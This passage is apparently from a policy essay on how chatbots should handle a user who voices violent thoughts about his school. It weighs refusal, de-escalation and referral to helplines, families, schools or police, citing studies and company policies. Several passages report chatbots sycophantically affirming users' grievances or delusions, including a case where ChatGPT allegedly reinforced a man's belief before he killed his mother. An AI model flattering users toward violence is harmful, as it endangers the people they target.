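The effect of a refusal on the user probably depends on how the model words it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and analysed the 3,200 responses. The models refused 77% of all requests and 95% of those concerning violent crime. In 70% of refusals they gave an ethical reason, which places the blame on the request and, by implication, on the person who made it. They cited their own rules in only 6%. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never apologized, whereas both companies' models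 from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals.

Li and colleagues were especially critical of refusals that treat the user as ill. When asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and urged the user to see a mental health professional if he was thinking of harming others. The researchers counted this as a form of sympathy, but argued that it can convey the same judgement as open disapproval and may provoke the user to contest the refusal.

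The criticism is persuasive when a user has revealed nothing about himself, because the model has guessed at a disorder from one request. It is weaker for the boy, who volunteered that he keeps imagining his schoolmates dead. A model that mentions help in reply is taking him at his word, though it could still do so clumsily, for instance by telling him that people who think this way need treatment.

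Experiments on how users react to refusals support the concern about wording more than the fear that a refusal could lead to violence. In research that Li and colleagues summarize, Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people often found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that people disliked unexplained refusals more than answers that gave safe general information and withheld the harmful details. But a refusal can frustrate a person without making them more dangerous. Li and colleagues studied only the models' text and did not test whether any style of refusal causes shame or distrust.

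Defenders of refusal can accept most of this and change the wording. "I won't write a story about killing people at your school" is firm without calling the boy sick or wicked. They can also argue that compliance has emotional effects. A resentful boy who gets his story may feel that someone finally understands why his classmates should die. The evidence doesn't show whether refusal or compliance is worse. But a ban is harder to soften than a refusal, because the company is still cutting the person off, even if it explains why politely.

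### Moving to another account or chatbot

A user whom a chatbot turns away can try again with another account or another chatbot. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used a second account, and CCDH's tests suggest that a determined user could have found a more compliant chatbot within minutes. According to Anthropic, when Claude ended a conversation under the 2025 rule, the user could immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. That is suitable for a measure against abuse, but it would hardly delay someone planning an attack.

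Companies have responded by making it harder for banned users to return. OpenAI tries to detect those who open new accounts, and Anthropic forbids them to evade a ban by using another account, including someone else's. The prosecutors sent their letters to about ten companies, including Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Character.AI. If all of them adopted the same safeguards, a refused user would have fewer other chatbots to turn to, but he could still download an openly released model and run it on his own computer, where no company could end the chat.

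Supporters can argue that refusal helps by delaying some users, even if it doesn't stop everyone. A boy who types a request on a bad evening may not bother to open another account, and by morning he may no longer want the story. Delay is least useful against someone who has spent months preparing, who is the most worrying kind of user and will put up with some inconvenience.

A ban protects the company's own product more reliably than it protects the public, because the company can no longer see what the person writes after he moves elsewhere. If his messages become more specific, the next company won't know about the earlier ones, and if he runs a model on his own laptop, no company will see the new ones.

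Users can also stay and learn to hide what would end the conversation. A predictable rule is easy for outsiders to test, but also easy for users to learn. If mentioning his own school ends the chat, the boy may invent a name for the school and continue. The prosecutors' lasting crisis protocol would help here because it would depend on what he had already disclosed, not on how he phrased the next request.

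### How this view answers the five messages

A strict defender of refusal would have the chatbot decline to discuss the boy's first message, give him a crisis number and end the chat. This is hard to defend because he hasn't asked for anything, so the chatbot has nothing to withhold except conversation. A milder defender would let the chatbot reply with concern and refuse only if he made a request.

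The view is easier to defend when applied to the second message, in which the boy asks for a story about a student who kills everyone at school. The chatbot would decline to write it. If it judged the request alone, it would have to either refuse every writer who wanted such a story or write this one. If it also considered the first message, it could refuse the boy and still help writers, but it would then be judging the person, which supporters had hoped to avoid.

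When the boy says he admires a past attacker, the chatbot would decline to describe the man's life and character. OpenAI's October measures also restrict what ChatGPT tells anyone about past attackers, whatever their reason for asking.

The fourth message is the strongest case for refusal. The boy wants a scene in which real classmates die in a real building, and few people have a good reason to want one. The chatbot would refuse, and many supporters would also have it end the chat. If he started again and the same thing happened, OpenAI might pause his account.

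Then he says he has chosen a day. He again asks for nothing, so a refusal would not withhold anything from him. If the chatbot ends the conversation, he still has the date, and he has learned that mentioning it ends the chat. Under Anthropic's 2025 instruction, the chatbot would keep the chat open if he seemed to be in imminent danger of hurting someone. OpenAI might call the police under its April policy. Neither company relies on refusal alone at this point, and the prosecutors don't ask them to.

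## The view that a model should keep talking and calm the person

People who want a chatbot to keep talking worry about what the user will do after the chat ends. They think a user who talks about killing people may never have mentioned it to anyone else, and that a listener who stays has a chance to slow that person down. They don't want the chatbot to supply everything the user asks for.

### Reasons to stay in the conversation

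Many attackers are in despair. Mother Jones calls suicidality a core factor in many mass shootings, and both the Tumbler Ridge attacker and the man accused of the Florida State shooting had expressed suicidal thoughts. The threat of prison means little to someone who expects to die. But suicidal crises often pass, and police negotiators and clinicians have long experience talking to people until the crisis is over.

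Negotiators think of hostage-takers in a similar way. Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano (2005), in *Crisis (hostage) Negotiation*, describe most of them as people whose ways of coping have failed, so that emotion has taken over from reason. The negotiator tries to restore the person's ability to cope by making contact, building rapport, buying time, defusing strong emotions and gathering information that helps the police decide what to do next. Wells, in *Transitions in Negotiation*, considers a father who has barricaded himself and his daughter in their home and is threatening to kill them both. No negotiator would hang up on him, but the comparison is limited because the father has already acted and the boy may just be trying out a shocking sentence.

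Some threat assessment practitioners also doubt that bans work. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the Tumbler Ridge ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by leaving the user to find another chatbot. But these practitioners want trained people to look into such cases, and don't propose that a chatbot counsel the person instead.

### The negotiator's stairway

The FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit developed the Behavioral Change Stairway Model to guide negotiators. It has five stages, which the negotiator works through in order: active listening, empathy, rapport, influence and behavioural change.

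In active listening, the negotiator shows the person that they have been heard and invites them to say more. When the boy writes that he keeps imagining everyone at his school dead, a chatbot could reply, "You keep picturing everyone at school dead. When did that start?" Empathy means trying to understand what the boy feels and why, so the chatbot might write, "I wonder if something has happened there that's hard to bear." To build rapport, it might write, "I'm glad you told me. I'd like to hear what an ordinary day there is like." Only then would it try to influence him, perhaps with "Could we think about what would make tomorrow easier?" Finally, it would ask him to do something, perhaps with "Would you go and sit with someone at home tonight, and tell them school has got this bad?"

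The chatbot shouldn't send all five replies at once, because each depends on his answer to the one before. If he says the pictures began last week and terrify him, he may be having intrusive thoughts, and he would need reassurance more than attempts to influence him.

CREST's *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models* describes an experiment in which University of Twente researchers tested whether the order matters, using a later version of the stairway designed for suicidal people. Participants imagined standing on the edge of a bridge, contemplating suicide, while a pre-programmed negotiator texted them. Some received messages that built empathy, rapport and trust before asking them to move to safety, and 55% agreed. Of those asked at the start, 32% agreed. Both groups ended with medium to high trust, so asking too early did not seem to damage the relationship.

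This experiment is unusually close to a chatbot conversation, because the negotiator was a script and had no voice. But the participants were not suicidal, and they gave up nothing by climbing back over an imaginary fence. The sample was also small. *Theory in practice* (2024), a conference abstract on the same experiment, reports 94 participants, so if the researchers split them evenly, the two approaches differed by about 11 people. The result favours patience, though it also suggests that a chatbot can risk an early request when danger seems close. In a survey of 84 working negotiators from 14 countries, 78% likewise said they had sometimes changed a person's behaviour without completing every stage.

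### The Project BETA rules

Emergency psychiatrists have written more detailed rules. Richmond, Berlin and colleagues set out ten for hospital staff in *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient*, part of a set of guidelines on agitation called Project BETA. They prefer the phrase "helping the patient calm himself" to "calming the patient", which suggests that one person is dominating the other. The table applies each rule to the boy's first message, using invented replies.

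| Rule | What hospital staff do | A possible reply to the boy |
|---|---|---|
| Respect personal space | Stay at least two arm's lengths away | "You don't have to tell me more than you want to." |
| Do not be provocative | Keep hands visible and never humiliate the patient | "I'm not going to tell you off for saying that." |
| Establish verbal contact | Let one person do the talking, and give a name and role | "I'm an AI, not a counsellor, but I can talk this through with you." |
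| Be concise | Use short sentences and repeat them | "That sounds heavy. What happened today?" |
| Identify wants and feelings | Ask what the patient hoped for | "What were you hoping I'd say?" |
| Listen closely | Repeat back what the patient said | "Tell me if I have this right. It isn't one person you picture, it's everyone." |
| Agree, or agree to disagree | Find something to accept honestly | "If someone there is hurting you, that's wrong and it should stop." |
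| Set clear limits | State them as facts, not threats | "Hurting them would not be OK, and I won't help with it." |
| Offer choices and optimism | Propose realistic alternatives to violence | "We could talk about what's behind this, or plan how to tell someone at home." |
| Debrief | After using force, explain why and hear the patient's side | No reply yet, because the chatbot hasn't overruled him. |

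Staff combine these rules in a loop. The clinician listens, finds a way to agree with or validate the patient's position, states what she wants him to do, such as sit down, and then listens again. She may need a dozen rounds or more, and Richmond and colleagues observe that inexperienced staff tend to give up after a brief attempt. They think de-escalation often works in under five minutes, and that a dozen rounds should take ten at most. A chatbot can repeat the loop indefinitely without tiring, which is probably its main advantage over a nurse.

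### Motivational interviewing

Both methods were designed for emergencies, and the boy's first message may not signal one. Motivational interviewing suits a slower conversation. The psychologist William Miller developed it for people with drinking problems, and later refined it with Stephen Rollnick. It assumes that people often have mixed feelings about changing. If a counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it and talks himself out of changing. The counsellor instead asks open questions, recognizes the client's strengths, reflects back and summarizes what he says, and listens for the client's own reasons to change.

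A chatbot could write to the boy, "Part of you keeps going back to this picture, and part of you wanted to tell someone about it. What made you want to say it?" If he answers that he doesn't want to become that sort of person, the chatbot could build on that by asking what sort of person he would rather be, and what has helped on days when the picture didn't come to mind.

The method depends on choosing what to reflect. When a man says "they deserve it, but my mum would never get over it", a counsellor reflects the part about his mother. A chatbot that reflected everything he said would give his reasons for killing as much attention as his reasons against it.

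### Validating a feeling without endorsing the aim

To validate the boy's feelings, a chatbot has to find something it can accept in what he writes. Richmond and colleagues describe three honest ways for a clinician to agree with a patient. She can agree with a fact, for example that a nurse has tried three times to draw his blood. If the patient complains that the police disrespected him, she can agree that everyone deserves respect without accepting his account of what happened. Or she can agree that other people would probably be upset in the same situation.

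Suppose the boy says that classmates filmed him crying and passed the video around. The chatbot could accept this, say that nobody should treat a person like that, and add that most people would be furious, without agreeing that anyone should die. One rough check is whether a reply would still make sense if he had never mentioned killing, as "That was cruel" would. "I can see why you want them gone" fails that check.

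Richmond and colleagues also advise clinicians to agree with the patient as much as possible. On its own, that advice would be dangerous for a sycophantic chatbot to follow. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. Over an evening, a chatbot might move from "that was cruel" to "they're monsters" to "they have it coming", with each reply going only slightly further than the last. A threat assessor with psychiatric expertise told Mother Jones that chatbots keep people engaged by mirroring their thoughts and "can be really good at the care and feeding of a delusion."

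Clinicians have a safeguard against this drift because they end each round of their loop with a request, while a sycophantic chatbot only listens and agrees. In an example from Richmond and colleagues, a man is enraged by his girlfriend's infidelity and his friends' teasing. The clinician agrees in principle that his anger is justified, then tells him she wants to hear more but can't until he regains control.

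There is less consensus on how far to go along with a false belief. If a patient thinks someone is following him, Richmond and colleagues advise the clinician to imagine how this could be true and discuss who might want to harm him. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is firmer. In its sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, ChatGPT acknowledges that he is frightened and under stress, then says plainly that no aircraft can do this. The firmer approach seems safer for a chatbot. The chatbot that discussed revenge with a user who believed his AI girlfriend had been murdered had gone along with his belief, and it could not see what he was doing in the meantime.

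OpenAI's results suggest that training can improve this balance. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving severe mental health symptoms, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company intended 92% of the time, according to automated graders, compared with 27% for the previous version. But the graders applied OpenAI's own standard, and clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide, and emotional reliance on AI, but not threats to other people.

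### What the trials of de-escalation measured

Many hospitals and police forces teach de-escalation, but there is little evidence that it prevents violence. Cochrane's *Using de-escalation to prevent violence in aggressive people*, a systematic review with searches up to September 2017, included only one completed trial. It involved 306 people with dementia, aged 86 on average, in 16 French nursing homes. Three months after staff training ended, residents' agitation had improved by about six points more than in the comparison group, on a scale from 29 to 203. Verbal aggression fell slightly, but physical aggression showed no difference. The trial did not count injuries, and the reviewers rated its evidence very low quality.

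Cochrane's *De-escalation techniques for psychosis-induced aggression or agitation*, whose search ended in 2016, checked 345 records and found no randomized trials of these techniques in people with psychosis.

*Does De‐Escalation Training Work?* (Engel, McManus and Herold, 2020) identified 64 evaluations of training from a 40-year period, mostly in nursing and psychiatry and none involving police officers. The evaluations reported slight to moderate improvements and few harms, but almost all had questionable designs.

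Better trials of police training followed. CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, a US Justice Department assessment, describes a trial in Louisville, Kentucky, where 1,049 officers learned to recognize a crisis, listen actively and use time and distance to avoid force. Researchers split the force's nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomly chose the order in which they trained, so that trained officers could be compared with colleagues still waiting. After training, use of force fell by about 28%, injuries to citizens by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%.

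In a second trial, 1,563 officers in Indianapolis took a shorter version of the course. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) reports that the number of people officers used force against fell by 19.6% and the number injured by 25.2%. Injuries to officers did not change significantly, and many of the improvements in officers' attitudes faded.

Other courses have done less well. In *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training*, Engel and Cherkauskas (2026) found eight sufficiently rigorous studies of officers' behaviour in the field, covering six courses. Only ICAT and a Chicago course on decision-making showed evidence of reducing force. Cincinnati's police based their own course on ICAT, but it had no measurable effect on force or injuries. In Virginia Beach and Tempe, body-camera footage showed trained officers using more of the skills,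 but they did not use less force overall. Engel and Cherkauskas helped run some of the trials they review, including the one in Indianapolis, though they also report their own disappointing result from Cincinnati.

All these police trials are limited as evidence about chatbots because an officer decides whether to use force, so training can reduce force by changing the officer even if the citizen is just as angry as before. *Trauma-informed Care Training in Trauma and Emergency Medicine* has the same limitation in its report that emergency staff restrained patients less often after a four-hour Project BETA course. A chatbot can't use force, so it can help only by changing what the other person does, which the police trials barely measured. Officers' injuries fell in Louisville, which hints that citizens may have been calmer, but the Indianapolis trial did not find the same result.

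### Asking about it directly

A chatbot that keeps talking will eventually have to ask the user whether they intend to commit violence. Some people worry that the question could plant or strengthen the idea. In a survey of 103 English general practitioners, a third had the same worry about suicide, believing that asking about suicidal behaviour could bring on thoughts of self-harm.

Studies have not found that asking people about suicide harms them. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues reviewed 13 papers in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014) and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about them. In the largest comparison, researchers asked 1,172 high-school students about suicide and did not ask another 1,170. Two days later, the students who had been asked were no more distressed than the others.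 DeCou and Schumann pooled the results of 13 articles in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) and also found no significant harm.

These averages include some people who felt worse. One study that Dazzi and colleagues reviewed followed 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts. Their suicidal feelings rose in 16.4% of 764 assessment sessions and fell in 17.5%. A chatbot that asks such questions should therefore continue the conversation so the person can answer.

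Both reviews concern suicide, so they can't establish that asking about killing other people is equally safe. It may be, because a person who is already imagining it learns nothing new from the question. But many suicidal people dread their thoughts, whereas some people enjoy violent fantasies, and a question can invite them to add details. A cautious chatbot would ask about intent, as in "Are you thinking of really doing this?", but would never ask a question that extends the fantasy, such as "Who would be first?"

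### Whether a chatbot can change someone's mind

Chatbots can be persuasive. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average. The effect was still there two months later. The chatbot answered each person's own evidence in detail, which few friends or relatives could do.

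The experiment's success is in tension with motivational interviewing, which discourages arguing, but it may not carry over to violence. Facts can undermine a conspiracy theory, but a wish for revenge may be tied to humiliation and to a boy's whole idea of himself. The experiment measured beliefs, not whether someone who was thinking of killing people thought about it less. A chatbot persuasive enough to talk the boy out of an attack could also strengthen his resolve if it began to take his side.

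### Presence, authority and attention

Critics doubt that methods designed for people will work through a screen. Richmond and colleagues themselves attribute about 90% of emotional information in spoken English to body language, especially tone of voice. That figure comes from a handbook on verbal self-defence and is probably too precise to trust, but much of their advice does depend on having a body. They also recommend a team of four to six people, partly to show the patient that staff won't accept violence. If talking fails, the team can use medication or restraint as a last resort, just as a police negotiator can call on armed colleagues outside.

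The boy can close the app, which weakens a chatbot's position, but he may also be more willing to talk because nobody is about to restrain him. The text-message experiment suggests that some steps of the stairway can work through text alone, at least with people who are only imagining a crisis. Stalling is harder to transfer to a chatbot. A negotiator stalls so that emotions can cool and colleagues can prepare, whereas a chatbot that keeps a teenager talking until four in the morning may only leave him tired.

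Long conversations could also reward a person's fixation on violence with attention. A schoolboy in Finland who stabbed three girls in May 2025 had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to a CNN report cited by Mother Jones. He was seeking information more than comfort, so his case doesn't show that sympathetic talk is harmful, but months of access to a chatbot did not stop him.

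Advice from Richmond and colleagues partly answers this objection because it distinguishes between kinds of angry patients. Someone who has been cheated or humiliated wants to be heard, and the clinician should listen. Others are angry at the whole world, enjoy causing fear and want an emotional reaction. With them, the clinician should reply without emotion, keep returning to the available choices and set firm limits. A chatbot could do the same, but it would first have to work out which kind of person is typing, and "I keep imagining everyone at my school dead" could come from either.

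Another precaution is to keep the conversation on the boy and away from the scene he imagines. The chatbot can ask about his day, his friends and whatever happened in the corridor, and respond flatly when he brings up the killing. It can also discourage him from relying on it. In another of OpenAI's sample replies, ChatGPT tells a user who says he prefers talking to AI that it is there to add to what people give him, not replace them.

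### How this view answers the five messages

The chatbot responds to the boy's first message by restating what he said, asking what is going on at school and making clear that it isn't shocked. Unless he seems to be in immediate danger, a helpline number can wait for a message or two, because a number on its own could end the conversation just as a refusal would.

If the user asks for a story in which a student kills everyone at school, most supporters would have the chatbot decline because of what he has just said, and ask about the student instead. It might say, "I'd rather not write that one after what you told me. What has happened to him before the story starts?" The question lets the user talk about himself indirectly. But he may answer with a list of grievances that makes the killing seem justified, and the chatbot would then have to leave the fiction and ask about him directly.

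When the boy says he admires a past attacker, the chatbot should show curiosity about him rather than recount the attacker's life. It could ask, "What is it about him that stays with you?" If the boy says that nobody ignored the man afterwards, he has revealed that he feels ignored, and the chatbot can reply to that. It should also say in one sentence, without lecturing, that it disagrees with his admiration. If it only asked questions, he might think it shared his opinion.

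When the boy names his school and classmates in the fourth message, the chatbot applies the rule about limits first. It says, "I won't write about real people being killed. I'm worried about you, and about them. Are you thinking of hurting them?" The chatbot refuses the content as firmly as under the previous view, but it keeps talking with him. If he says it was only a story, the chatbot can accept that he may be telling the truth and still ask what those classmates did.

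Then he says he has chosen a day. There is no time to work through the stairway's steps, and the Twente experiment suggests that little is lost by asking early. The chatbot would ask whether he means to kill people on that day, tell him plainly not to, and ask him to go now to an adult in the house and show them the conversation. It would give him a crisis line and keep replying while he decided. A human negotiator would already have colleagues listening in at this stage, but a chatbot acting alone can learn what the boy does next only from what he tells it.

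## The view that a model should bring in other people

People who hold this view think a chatbot's most useful reply to someone who might be dangerous is one that leads to a person who can intervene, because a chatbot cannot lock away a gun, search a bedroom or talk to a boy's teachers. They value calm conversation mainly because it makes that introduction possible, and they dislike ending the chat because nobody else then learns what the user said. Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker whose company connects chatbot users with helplines, says in Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) that if an AI shuts down the conversation after someone discloses a crisis, "no one knows that happened".

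In 2021 the US Secret Service published a study of 67 plots against American schools that people had stopped between 2006 and 2018. Most came to light because the plotters had told someone or written about their intentions, and schoolmates were often the ones who reported them. The study could include only plots that someone discovered, so it doesn't show how many others ended because a student lost interest. But it does suggest a danger in confiding in chatbots. A student who might once have told a friend can now tell a chatbot instead, so a friend who would have gone to a teacher never hears about the plot.

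Friends don't reliably report threats either. *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) cites a survey of 3,756 high-school students in which 12% recalled being threatened at school in the past 30 days. School authorities heard about only 26% of the threats.

### Crisis lines

The simplest way to bring in someone else is to give the user a phone number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired Taylor's company, ThroughLine, which maintains and constantly checks a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. When a chatbot detects signs of a crisis, it passes the user to ThroughLine, which finds an available service nearby that is staffed by people. O'Leary also promised the Canadian government that ChatGPT would direct people to local helplines when it has their location.

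ThroughLine's work has so far covered self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders, and the best-known crisis lines were developed mainly for people at risk of suicide. These lines may still suit someone with violent thoughts, especially if he is also suicidal. A counsellor can listen, ask whether he has a weapon nearby and call for help if someone is in immediate danger. But a boy who imagines other people dead and has no wish to die may decide that a suicide line isn't meant for him.

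AI companies don't appear to have published figures on how many users call the number a chatbot gives them, so it is hard to know how much these referrals achieve. Outsiders can test whether a chatbot makes the referral. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes more than 4,000 test prompts, which the institute ran before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. These tests concerned mental health, and ChatGPT may do better or worse when users talk about hurting others.

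### Parents and trusted contacts

A relative can stay with someone all night, which no helpline can do. According to OpenAI's April 2026 policy, parents who link their ChatGPT account to their child's cannot read the conversations, and any alert they receive about acute distress contains only what they need to keep the child safe. The company has planned a similar arrangement for adults, who would name a trusted contact in advance. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported on the idea in September 2025, and the April policy still described it as coming soon.

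Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but the parent accounts received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If OpenAI's system treats violent thoughts in the same way, the boy could send all five of his messages from a new account without his parents being alerted. Teenagers who register as adults may get even less protection. The institute's adult-registered accounts never switched to the teen version, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13.

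Alerting family is risky when a user may harm others, because the relative contacted may be the target. Mother Jones describes a Connecticut man who killed his 83-year-old mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly affirmed his belief that she had tried to poison him. A message to her about his state of mind might have saved her, or it might have confirmed his suspicions. A company that contacts relatives about violence therefore has to check first whom the user has been talking about. A lonely adult may also have nobody to name as a contact.

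### Exit programmes and online redirection

Exit programmes help people leave violent movements, often by introducing them to former members. They can offer practical help as well as argument, since someone who leaves may lose most of his friends at once. These programmes suit a user who has absorbed an ideology. The boy hasn't mentioned a cause, so a programme for former neo-Nazis would probably make little sense to him.

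ThroughLine wants to extend its service to violent extremism and is discussing this with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that followed the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand. Taylor told Reuters that the tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. Developers are testing the technology but haven't set a release date or decided whether it would alert the authorities about dangerous users. Taylor said they would consider the risk of making someone's behaviour worse. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the idea but thought its success might depend on follow-up and on the quality of the services users are referred to.

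The Redirect Method, an older scheme, shows how hard that is to measure. Google's sister company Jigsaw developed it with the counter-extremism firm Moonshot. It placed advertisements beside search results for extremist material, and these led to videos that undercut the extremists' claims. An eight-week pilot reached about 320,000 people. RAND, a research institute, evaluated a later American campaign in 2018 and found that people clicked on the advertisements about as often as advertisers would normally expect. It could not tell whether the videos changed anyone's views or behaviour. A chatbot company could easily run into the same problem if it measured success by how many helpline numbers it displayed.

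The Christchurch Call Foundation and the Canadian organization Digital Public Square are also building a test of how chatbots handle conversations about extremism. Windeler and Rice explain that a simulated user talks to each chatbot at length and graders then score the conversation. The experts who check that the scenarios are realistic include practitioners who work with people leaving extremist movements. The results, which they promised for later in 2026, could show which chatbots make a sensible referral, but not whether a real person would follow it, because the users are simulated.

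### School threat-assessment teams

The boy's school may already have people trained for his situation. According to EdSurge's *Schools Are Desperate to Stop Violence. Will These New Guidelines Help?* (2024), 64% of American public schools had a threat-assessment team in the 2019–20 school year, and nine states now require them. Under the Virginia model, which the psychologist Dewey Cornell helped develop, a team usually includes a school administrator, a police officer assigned to the school and at least one mental health professional.

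The team first asks what a threat meant. Cornell and Lovegrove point out that a student who says "I'm gonna kill you" may be joking, letting off steam, looking for a fight or planning a murder. The team follows a seven-step decision tree. Its members can resolve a "transient" threat, one that poses no serious danger, without involving the whole team. A "substantive" threat leads to a fuller assessment and, in the most serious cases, a police officer's advice on investigation and security. In either case the team tries to solve the problem behind the threat. If classmates had been passing round a video of the boy crying, a team could find out and stop them, which a chatbot could not do.

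Cornell and his colleagues tested the model in a randomized trial in one school district. They trained teams in 20 schools and made another 20 wait a year. During that year the schools identified 201 students who had made threats, split almost evenly between the two groups. The table shows how the schools responded to these students.

| Response to the student | Trained schools | Schools still waiting |
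|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 56% | 25% |
| Meeting with parents | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Move to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

Only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, too few to compare the groups. The trial is good evidence that trained teams get students who make threats more help and exclude them less often, but it doesn't show that the teams prevent violence. Supporters of this view can still cite the trial, because students in trained schools were much more likely to see a counsellor.

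Later work suggests that teams can tell serious threats from others, though not perfectly. The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* summarizes a study of 844 threats in 339 schools. Students attempted to carry out only 2.5% of them, and threats classified as substantive were 36 times more likely to lead to an attempt than those classified as transient. But when raters classified a sample of the same case descriptions, they agreed only 70% of the time. A chatbot has much less information than these raters did.

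Cornell told EdSurge that schools mean different things by "threat assessment" and don't always base it on evidence. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, notes that research on the programmes' impact has lagged behind their spread.

A chatbot also has no obvious way to reach such a team. OpenAI's April policy mentions parents, trusted contacts and the police, but not schools. The school will learn about the boy's messages only if a parent, a police officer or the boy himself reports them. This is a strong reason for the chatbot to help him tell someone there.

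### When companies call the police

When a flagged conversation suggests serious harm, OpenAI's reviewers pass it to investigators, who examine it more closely using structured criteria. The company goes to the police only if the investigators find an "imminent and credible" risk to other people. It did not report the Tumbler Ridge attacker because it judged that the case did not meet this threshold.

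The wording of the threshold has hardly changed, but OpenAI now applies it more loosely. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company can treat the danger as imminent. O'Leary wrote in her February letter that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months earlier. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, so that warnings would reach the right officers quickly.

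OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the looser criteria made. The company also didn't disclose which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is roughly one referral per five million users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for data from governments in the first half of the year. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of emergency, but the company now seems to volunteer information much more often than governments urgently request it.

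OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports of two cases. One concerned cyberstalking in Florida. In the other, police arrested a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic tag and barred him from approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had calmed him, encouraged him or treated it all as a story.

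A referral is most useful to the police when they have other evidence to compare it with. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese report on another Florida case, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and then himself. He said she didn't know about the threats. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges, received eight years' probation, and was ordered to stay away from her, give up guns and complete a psychological course.

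OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. Mother Jones quotes an August 2025 policy that the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. This is defensible when a user endangers only himself, but many attackers are also suicidal. Someone who tells ChatGPT that he wants to die, but not that he wants to kill his classmates, would not qualify for a referral under that policy.

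### The therapist's duty to warn

Therapists have faced the same choice for decades. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody told the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many other American states adopted some version of this duty.

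In *Tarasoff*, which people often cite as a reason for AI companies to call the police, the police already knew about the threat. The court held that therapists had a duty to protect the intended victim, which might mean warning her, calling the police or doing something else. Reporting a user to an overstretched police force does not necessarily protect anyone.

A therapist may also be able to arrange a hospital bed, which OpenAI's reviewers cannot do. US law lets companies disclose a user's data in an emergency, as Huxiu explains, but leaves them to set most of their own safety standards. Canadian authorities have promised to require companies to report threats. Such a law would need careful drafting, because a company that is penalized for failing to report a threat but not for raising a false alarm will tend to report anything that looks frightening.

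### False alarms, privacy and silence

Michael German, a former FBI agent who investigated violent extremism, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms". Attackers are so rare that even careful reviewers will mostly flag people who would never have hurt anyone. Some of them will be teenagers with intrusive thoughts, and a visit from armed officers could terrify them. German added that the police have responded badly to many genuine warnings. OpenAI has cited the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes families.

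The best reply is to refer most cases to someone other than the police. American public schools recorded about 480,000 student threats of physical attack in 2007–08, and serious attacks in schools are very rare, so schools have long experience with threats that come to nothing. In the first field test of the Virginia model, teams resolved 70% of 188 threats as transient, and principals later reported that students had carried out none of the 188. A company could similarly ask independent threat assessors to review uncertain cases before anyone sends the police. This would reduce the harm of a false alarm, though more strangers would read the user's messages.

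One objection to referral concerns privacy. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) introduces an interview with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, about what people lose when companies watch for danger. Signal cannot read its users' messages, so it has nothing to report. Supporters of referral can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations and let staff read some of them, so a user gains little privacy if the staff then do nothing. This is a good argument for acting on a credible plan that a reviewer has already found, but it doesn't justify reading more conversations to find one.

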